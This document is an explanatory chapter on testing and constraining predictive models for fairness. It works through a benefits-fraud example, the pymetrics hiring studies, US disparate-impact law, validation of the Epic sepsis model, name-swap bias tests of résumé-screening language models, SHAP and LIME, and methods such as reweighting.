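*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a related result about three conditions on scores. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are overpaid, and likewise for other scores. The second is that overpaid people have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people with correct payments also have the same average score in both groups. A model can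 meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same overpayment rate.

The benefits office shows why. Call the average score of overpaid people x and that of everyone else y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its overpayment rate, so:

Group A: 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

Group B: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model gives every overpaid person a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

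The office therefore has to decide which measures to make equal. If it keeps the results for group A as they are, it has these options:

| Measures made equal | Precision in B | Detection rate in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection rate | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 50% | 27% | 6.7% |
| Detection rate and false positive rate | 69% | 60% | 6.7% |

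Using the rule in the second row spares correct claimants in group B but misses nearly three-quarters of the group's overpayments. The third row looks best, but the office might not be able to achieve it, because it needs a model that is better at telling group B's correct claims from its overpaid ones.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell and colleagues, in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), examined five real datasets and found many models that nearly met several conditions at once. Better prediction also narrows the gap between false positive rates. If the benefits system had 90% precision and the same detection rate, those rates would be 0.7% and 1.7%. Group B's rate would still be 2.25 times group A's, but the difference would affect about one correct claimant in a hundred, compared with about one in twelve at 50% precision.

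The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. In a simple version of his 2021 argument, everyone in one room holds a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone in another holds one that lands heads 40% of the time. A forecaster who knows the coins predicts heads in the first room and tails in the second. Everyone in the first room whose coin lands tails is a false positive, so the false positive rate is 100% there and 0% in the other room. Yet the forecaster uses the right information about every coin and ignores which room its owner is in. Hedden concludes that, of the common statistical measures, fairness might require only calibration.

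The argument works because the coins' chances are known. If the benefits office had estimated the 10% and 20% rates from past findings instead of a random sample, the difference might only reflect where investigators had looked, as in the north-and-south example. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it is no reason for an office to skip investigating them.

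The office can also ask who suffers from each kind of error. The false positive rate deserves more weight if an investigation stops payments than if it only requests a payslip. Making investigations less harmful would also make the disparity less harmful, without changing any score. The theorems show which measures the office cannot equalise together, but not which matters most.

### Four million job applications

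The largest published test of this kind concerns pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants through online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's employees from random people in the pymetrics database by how they played. The model then scored applicants, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so a human was unlikely to read an application from someone who wasn't recommended.

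*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, the company that supplied them could remove confidential information but not block publication. The researchers compared each group's recommendation rate with that of the most recommended group at the same position. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

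| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Ratio to White applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

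When all positions are pooled, every racial group passes the four-fifths rule, including smaller groups that the table omits. The company's own researchers had reported the same result. When positions are analysed separately, 10.6% of those tested show adverse impact on Black applicants. Bana explains in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that the average hides both effects if a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs.

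The paper also averages the ratios at individual positions, which gives 0.84 for Black applicants. This is lower than 0.90 partly because the comparison group at each position is whichever group did best there, so even White applicants average only 0.96.

Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications (39,986) to the affected positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Dunham's article mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. If the models had recommended every group at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. When the researchers combined race with sex, they found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 35% for Black men.

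Missing data are the study's main weakness. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, and the researchers did not estimate it because they had no names. They could test outcomes for Black applicants in only 772 of the 1,746 positions, so the 10.6% covers fewer than half of them. They expect their counts to be too low, because they left out people and positions that the models may also have disadvantaged. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not compare error rates.

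### The audit that pymetrics had passed

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had earlier given pymetrics a favourable report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. In the summer of 2020 they examined the company's source code and the records of seven completed models. The company selected five of these at random from recent work, added one that a client had heavily customised, and supplied the full data for only one of the seven. It paid for the audit through a grant to the researchers' university, which received all the money before the researchers delivered their findings. Four company employees are co-authors of the paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

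The auditors found that the code correctly applied the four-fifths rule and that no model used race or sex as an input. They also acted as a dishonest client, feeding the software distorted data about employees, but could not produce a biased model that passed the checks. However, they found that the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

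These findings are compatible with the later ones because the two studies tested different people. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a panel of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. Wilson and colleagues checked that procedure. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex, and they did not audit the company's yearly tests on real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues examined the real applicants, who may differ from the panel at any given position, so a model that passes on the panel can still fail on applicants to the bank that uses it.

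The studies also differ in how much they reveal about race. The company told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but only 40% of the applicants in the later data had reported their race, probably in part because employers could forbid pymetrics to ask. Brookings, a think tank, examined early hiring audits and concluded that audits alone will not produce accountability. The pymetrics audit supports that view because it covered the questions it was designed to cover but left out the one that mattered most to applicants.

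### People rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. If one vendor screens for many employers, the same person may fail every screening. Applicants could play the screening games only once every 330 days, so their results were reused when they applied for other jobs in that period, and 42 models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, though only 522 people applied to exactly ten.

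The researchers compared this excess of repeated rejections with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. They infer that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. But the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and a weak one would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used its own method.

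A simulation gives a more hopeful result. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 applicants for whom they obtained results received at least 52 recommendations. But people who applied only to positions similar to those they had already tried would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

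Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms leave more people without work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms employers use, and a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere will hire the runner-up. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. Their model ranks all the candidates, whereas pymetrics filtered them at a cut-off before a human looked. Their argument therefore addresses total employment but is less relevant to a person whom the filter repeatedly rejects.

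### The four-fifths rule in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of a protected characteristic (disparate treatment). It also prohibits neutral practices that disproportionately exclude one group without adequate justification (disparate impact). A low impact ratio is evidence of disparate impact, but it does not decide a case. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such alternatives, so their results do not establish that anyone broke the law.

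Bana told Dunham that the legal risk falls on the employer, not the vendor. But courts may hold vendors liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker alleges that software from Workday, a large vendor, unlawfully screened him out of more than 100 jobs. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. The case is ongoing.

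The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. A 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency later decided to stop investigating such complaints, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports. People who complain can expect a letter permitting them to sue on their own, as National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) explains.

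On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, declared the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional. The department said the 1978 guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The opinion would presume that common selection procedures are related to the job, and would require the person suing to find an equally effective alternative with less impact. Former EEOC leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions over many years had treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that they also objected to the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

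The guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are being phased out. The Labor Department's version, including the provision that Bommasani and colleagues cite for testing each job separately, lapsed on 26 October 2026. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, was still in force in early November. On 16 October the agency sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version and was planned to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

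None of this repeals the statute. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's opinion sets out the executive branch's position and is not a court ruling. Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) reports that experts therefore advise employers to keep testing for adverse impact.

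The changes to record-keeping may matter more to testers than the loss of the 0.8 threshold, which anyone can still apply. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending a requirement, in place since 1966, that larger employers report their workers' sex and race each year. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports the agency's view that it does not need these data to enforce the law. The agency also plans to drop the guidelines' separate requirement that employers keep records for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review warns that the two changes together could remove the main federal duty to collect applicants' demographic data, though some states and cities would keep their own requirements. Without such data, an employer can calculate an impact ratio only by guessing who belongs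 to which group.

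## Testing in new settings, with altered inputs and with explanations

Testers can use three methods to find out what a comparison of outcomes across groups does not show. They can run the model on the deployer's own data to see whether it works as well there as it did on the vendor's. They can change one input at a time, such as a person's name, to see whether her result changes. They can also calculate how much each fact contributed to her score. The last two methods do not require records of applicants' sex or race, so an employer that stopped collecting those records could still use them.

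### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so in 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis. The model is a weighted sum of facts about a patient, much like the benefits rule but with more facts. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

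Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning past cases they kept out of training. They often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

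In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. They used 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of the development data. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, a precision of 12%, and in all but 183 of those, staff had given antibiotics in time anyway.

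Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals bill inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores generated after staff had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

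A model that learns to predict when clinicians will act can look accurate by detecting that they have already acted. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. This is label leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect across 77,582 stays at the same hospital by changing which scores were counted.

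| Scores counted | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before any sign of treatment, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. That is also when an alert would be most useful, because in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Part of the drop may instead be due to the hospital having less information about a patient that early.

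### What later validations found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version did better than the first at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

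| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, despite a respectable AUROC. A model can therefore fail local validation because its AUROC is poor, as in 2021, or because a threshold that works elsewhere produces too many or too few alerts locally.

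The figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, so the model could not have helped those patients and the researchers excluded them.

Retraining does not remove the differences between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong, Currey and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the second version, which did worse at the two specialist centres, where cases are more complex. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

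The result also depends on whether the tester counts patients or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version, without retraining it, at three Boston-area hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). They first used one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked, for every hour of every stay, whether a high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

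Staff have to answer alerts as they arrive, so the hourly figures are closer to their experience. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found lower values when they counted every score, but the values fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their sites had retrained the model, but the two teams also calculated their figures differently, so the comparison does not show how much retraining helped.

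The Boston hospitals validated the sepsis model without showing its scores to the clinical teams. A benefits office that buys a model could do the same with a few months of its own claims, then investigate random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring claims. It could use the results to estimate the detection rate, the precision and each group's false positive rate, and to choose its own threshold. It should give the model only facts that were on file when each claimant applied, because later entries may reveal what an investigator found.

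### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

A model may do worse in a new place because the people there are different. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a less obvious cause, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but rely on different patterns. Which model it produces can depend on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

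Suppose the benefits office's old form had one box for a new address and phone number, and staff recorded a change of both whenever someone filled it in. Every past claim then has as many phone changes as address changes. A training procedure could put a weight of 0.6 on address changes alone, 0.6 on phone changes alone, or 0.3 on each. The three models would agree on the score for each past claim, so no test on past claims could tell them apart.

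The office then introduces an online form that records changes of address and phone number separately. A claimant with an income gap of 4% has moved three times but kept her phone number. The model that relies on addresses gives her a score of 0.27, the one that relies on phone numbers gives 0.06, and the one that uses both gives 0.13. With a threshold of 0.25, only the model that relies on addresses flags her.

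D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in every area they examined, which included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. These models performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which examined subgroups, changed conditions or altered inputs. A deployer should therefore test the particular model it will use and repeat the tests after retraining, even if the code and data have not changed.

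### Changing one input and nothing else

In an altered-input test, the tester takes a case, changes one attribute, and runs both versions through the system. If the attribute should not matter, any difference in the result is a warning. For example, a tester might submit each of 1,000 invented résumés to a screening system twice, once with a name common among White Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans.

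| | Black-sounding name: interview | Black-sounding name: rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **White-sounding name: interview** | 400 | 40 |
| **White-sounding name: rejection** | 20 | 540 |

The system offers interviews to 44% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 42% of those with Black-sounding names. In 940 pairs the name made no difference. If race had no effect on the other 60, they should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is:

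χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that went each way, 40 and 20, so χ² is 19²/60, or 6.0. By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. The two-proportion z-test, which ignores the pairing, gives a z of only 0.9 for the same results. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because the two résumés in each pair differ only in the name.

An even split would not show that the system treats candidates fairly. If 30 pairs had gone each way, the system would favour neither group on average, but the name would still have changed the result for 60 candidates. The tester should also swap one White-sounding name for another, to see how often the result changes when the apparent race stays the same.

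### Language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test on 14 of these models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

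The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. This gave White-named candidates an advantage of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. The 13 models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-named candidates, of between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

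Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better after their initial training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison between generations includes only one old model. They do show that the direction of bias depends on the model, so an employer cannot assume that a language model will repeat the familiar pattern of human discrimination.

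Results also change with the instructions and the setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, including in leading commercial models. Telling the models to avoid bias had seemed to work in simpler tests but failed here. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) similarly reports that, with Japanese résumés, all five models tested favoured women even when told to disregard names and gender.

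*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) warns that a small change of wording can reveal a bias that earlier tests missed. It cites a 2024 test by Gaebler and colleagues that found no significant effect of race or gender in GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues later found clear effects of both in the same model family. The two tests used different materials, so both results could be correct.

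A language model is harder to test than the benefits rule, which always combines two numbers in the same way. The model takes free text, including the employer's prompt. Gao and colleagues used one prompt throughout, chose settings that remove random variation and turned off step-by-step reasoning in some models. An employer that writes its own prompt or leaves reasoning on may get different results. It needs to test the exact model version, prompt and settings it will use, together, on its own job advertisements, and test again whenever any of these changes.

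### Why changing a name is not changing a group

*Bias in the Tails* (2026), another test of résumé screening, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It treats these labels as describing what a name suggests, not anyone's actual identity. A name may also suggest age, social class or religion, and a model may respond to any of these. A tester who uses only a few names could mistake a model's reaction to one particular name for a reaction to race.

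The larger problem is that a name-swap test leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. Groups differ in where their members live, which schools they attended and how often they have been out of work, partly because of past discrimination. A model that does not use names can still disadvantage a group by using these facts. The pymetrics models, for example, did not use names, so they would have passed a name-swap test despite the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found.

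The benefits rule would also pass, because changing the ethnicity on a claimant's file would not alter her score. But if people in group B move house more often, the rule could still flag them more often. Name swaps test whether a system reacts to a signal of group membership, so they do not replace a comparison of outcomes for real applicants.

### What SHAP and LIME calculate

When a system has too many inputs to test one at a time, an explanation method can suggest which ones to test. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate how much each input affected one person's score.

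*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method that works without access to a model's inner workings. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of a case, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. For the claimant with an income gap of 4% and three moves, the fitted sum would show that each further move adds about 0.12 to her score and each further percentage point of income gap adds about 0.01. These figures apply only to claims similar to hers.

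SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides up the difference between a person's result and a baseline, such as the average claimant. Suppose the average claimant has an income gap of 6% and has moved 0.5 times. The rule's weighted sum, z, is then −2.4 for the average claimant and −1.0 for this one. SHAP divides the difference of 1.4 as follows:

| Fact | This claimant | Average | Contribution to z |
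|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap | 4% | 6% | 0.05 × (4 − 6) = −0.1 |
| Changes of address | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 × (3 − 0.5) = +1.5 |
| Total | | | +1.4 |

Her income gap lowered her score slightly, and her moves account for the flag.

The division is harder if facts interact. Suppose another model adds 1 point for a large income gap, 1 point for a recent move, and 2 more if a claim has both. A claim with both gets 4 points. If SHAP adds the income gap first, the gap accounts for 1 point and the move for 3. If it adds the move first, the figures are reversed. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each fact gets 2 points. Ten facts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually uses methods that don't go through them all.

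The baseline is a choice too. If the office compared this claimant with people who had moved three times on average, the contribution of her moves would be zero, even though neither the model nor the claimant had changed. An explanation should therefore state its baseline.

### What an explanation can and cannot show

Explanations are useful for finding inputs that a model should not use. Suppose a new benefits model has an AUROC of 0.97, and SHAP shows that the input that usually contributes most is the number of letters the office has sent. Investigators send letters after they open a case, so the model has learned to recognise investigations already under way. The office should remove the input and expect the AUROC to fall.

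A model that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs had a similar fault. D'Amour and colleagues report that it relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. An explanation that highlighted the ink would have alerted a reviewer who knew what the marks meant, but a reviewer who did not might have thought they were harmless.

Explanations can also reveal differences that group averages hide. A model might favour women on one fact and disadvantage them on another, so that the effects cancel out and both sexes get interviews at the same rate. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each person's group from the SHAP contributions alone. If it does better than chance, he concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. But the second model could also succeed because one group has larger income gaps, which may be a legitimate reason for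 different scores. A positive result is therefore a reason for the office to look further, and someone still has to judge whether the difference is justified.

People can easily mistake an explanation of a model for a reason to believe it. Schmidt and Biessmann asked online workers to classify books and film reviews, with and without explanations of what a model would have predicted. Explanations more than doubled the workers' productivity, but this measure of productivity rises when workers agree with the model, even if the model is wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore propose a second measure, which compares how closely people's answers match the model's with how closely they match the correct ones. A value above 1 means people rely on the model too much.

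People who want to conceal how a model works can also make its explanations misleading, and even data scientists misread accurate ones. A correct explanation that the reader understands still describes only the model. The claimant's contribution of +1.5 from changes of address follows from the model's weight of 0.6, and SHAP cannot show whether that weight is justified.

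## Building limits into the model and its thresholds

Testing finds faults in an existing model. Developers can also try to prevent faults with constraints, which limit what a model may learn or how an organisation may use its scores. They can change the data before training, the training procedure, or the threshold after training. Each of these changes has drawbacks and can fail.

### Leaving out the protected characteristic

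The simplest constraint is to remove sex, ethnicity and similar facts from the training data. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this ineffective in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), because the remaining data usually reveals what was removed.

At the benefits office, 10% of group A's 8,000 claims and 20% of group B's 2,000 contain an overpayment. Suppose one postcode is home to 90% of group B and 10% of group A, and within each group the overpayment rate is the same in every postcode. A model given each claimant's group would score everyone in A at 0.10 and everyone in B at 0.20. If the office removes group from the model's inputs, the model can use only the postcode. That postcode has 2,600 claimants, of whom 440 are overpaid, so everyone there scores 0.17 and everyone elsewhere scores 0.10. Group B's average score is now 0.16 and group A's is 0.11, so about half of the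 original gap remains. The 800 members of group A in that postcode also score 0.17, although their true rate is 10%.

The office could remove the postcode too, but changes of address or family size might then act as proxies for the same characteristic, and each removal makes the model less accurate. Amsterdam left several such facts out of Smart Check and still found bias. Leaving out the characteristic itself stops a model from using it directly, which matters legally, but does little to equalise results between groups.

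### Changing how much each past case counts

Reweighting keeps all the data but gives some past cases more influence than others. Amsterdam's engineers used a form of it. In a common version, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, each case gets this weight:

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

In the benefits office's data, 80% of claims come from group A, 12% contain an overpayment, and 8% are overpaid claims from group A. The weight of an overpaid claim from group A is therefore 0.8 × 0.12 / 0.08, or 1.2.

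| Past claims | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, overpaid | 800 | 1.20 | 960 |
| Group A, correct | 7,200 | 0.98 | 7,040 |
| Group B, overpaid | 400 | 0.60 | 240 |
| Group B, correct | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1,760 |

The overpayment rate in the weighted data is 12% in both groups, so the data gives the model no basis for treating membership of group B, or a proxy for it, as a sign of overpayment.

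Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rates differed. If they differed because investigators checked group B more often, the weights partly undo that distortion. If group B's rate really is 20%, the weights train the model on a false rate, and it will miss more of that group's overpayments. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the office has to find out which one applies.

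Reweighting works with almost any training procedure, but Ferrara points out that changing the data can destroy useful patterns, and that such methods often don't firmly guarantee how much accuracy will be lost. Equal rates in the training data also do not guarantee equal results, as Amsterdam found in its pilot.

### Training under a bound

A more direct method is to put the limit into the training procedure itself. Training normally looks for the model with the lowest error. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the lowest error among models that keep a gap between groups within a bound. If the office wants to flag similar shares of each group, the problem is:

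minimise error(h) subject to |P(flag | group g) − P(flag)| ≤ ε for every group g

Here h is the model and ε is the largest gap the office will accept between a group's flag rate and the overall rate. The office could instead limit gaps in false positive rates, detection rates or both. It could not use this method to equalise precision, because precision is calculated only over the people a model flags, and that set changes with each model the procedure tests.

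To solve the problem, the procedure adds a penalty to the error for each gap beyond the bound:

L = error(h) + Σ λ × (gap − ε)

Each λ sets the penalty for one kind of gap. Agarwal and colleagues treat the calculation as a game between two players, both parts of the program. The learner trains the model with the lowest total loss under the current penalties. The other player then raises the penalty for any gap that exceeds the bound, and the learner trains again. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

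A penalty changes the loss from each decision. Without one, a wrongful flag and a missed overpayment each count as one error, so the learner flags a claim if the probability of an overpayment is above 50%. Suppose the penalty on group B's excess flags reaches 0.05. Group B makes 20% of claims, so flagging one of them adds 0.05/0.2 − 0.05, or 0.20, to the loss. Flagging a claim from group A subtracts 0.05. If the overpayment probability is p, flagging a group B claim has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.20, and not flagging it has an expected loss of p. The two are equal when p is 60%, which becomes group B's new cut-off. Group A's cut-off falls to 47.5%.

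The finished model does not need a claimant's group as an input, which is an advantage if the law forbids the office to use it. But without that input the model cannot apply the two cut-offs directly, so it becomes more lenient towards claims that resemble group B's. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised this effect in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In their example, a hiring model trained to select more women favours long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. At the benefits office, a group B claimant who lives in a mostly group A postcode might not benefit from the leniency, while a similar group A claimant in a mostly group B postcode would.

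The game also produces one model per round, and the most accurate solution is to pick one of them at random for each decision. Two claimants with identical files could then get different results by chance, which a benefits office would struggle to defend. Agarwal and colleagues suggest instead trying a grid of penalties and keeping a single model. This is practical with two groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more groups. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions if the office is equalising flag rates and six if it is equalising both error rates.

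They tested their method on four public datasets, training on 75% of each and evaluating on the rest. Almost every approach they compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though error rose more on Dutch census data. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Their method matched or beat the others in most comparisons.

On new data, the bound holds only up to a margin of error that is larger for smaller groups, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities. For most kinds of model, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 8,000 claims from group A and 2,000 from group B, it is about twice as large for group B.

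### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotonicity constraint requires a score to move in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a lender might require that higher debt never improves an applicant's credit score. In a weighted sum, the developer forbids a weight with the wrong sign, while in a more flexible model, the training procedure rejects any pattern that breaks the rule.

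Suppose a lender divides past borrowers into four equal groups, from least to most debt, and their default rates are 6%, 8%, 7% and 11%. An unconstrained model would treat the third group as safer than the second. A model whose predicted risk can't fall as debt rises could merge those two groups and use 7.5% for both. If the dip was due to chance, the constraint makes the model more accurate. It also prevents absurd explanations, such as telling applicants they should have borrowed more.

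Such a rule can also prevent a dangerous error like the one Rich Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Models trained on data from pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. A constraint that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have blocked the pattern, but only if someone had thought to add it beforehand.

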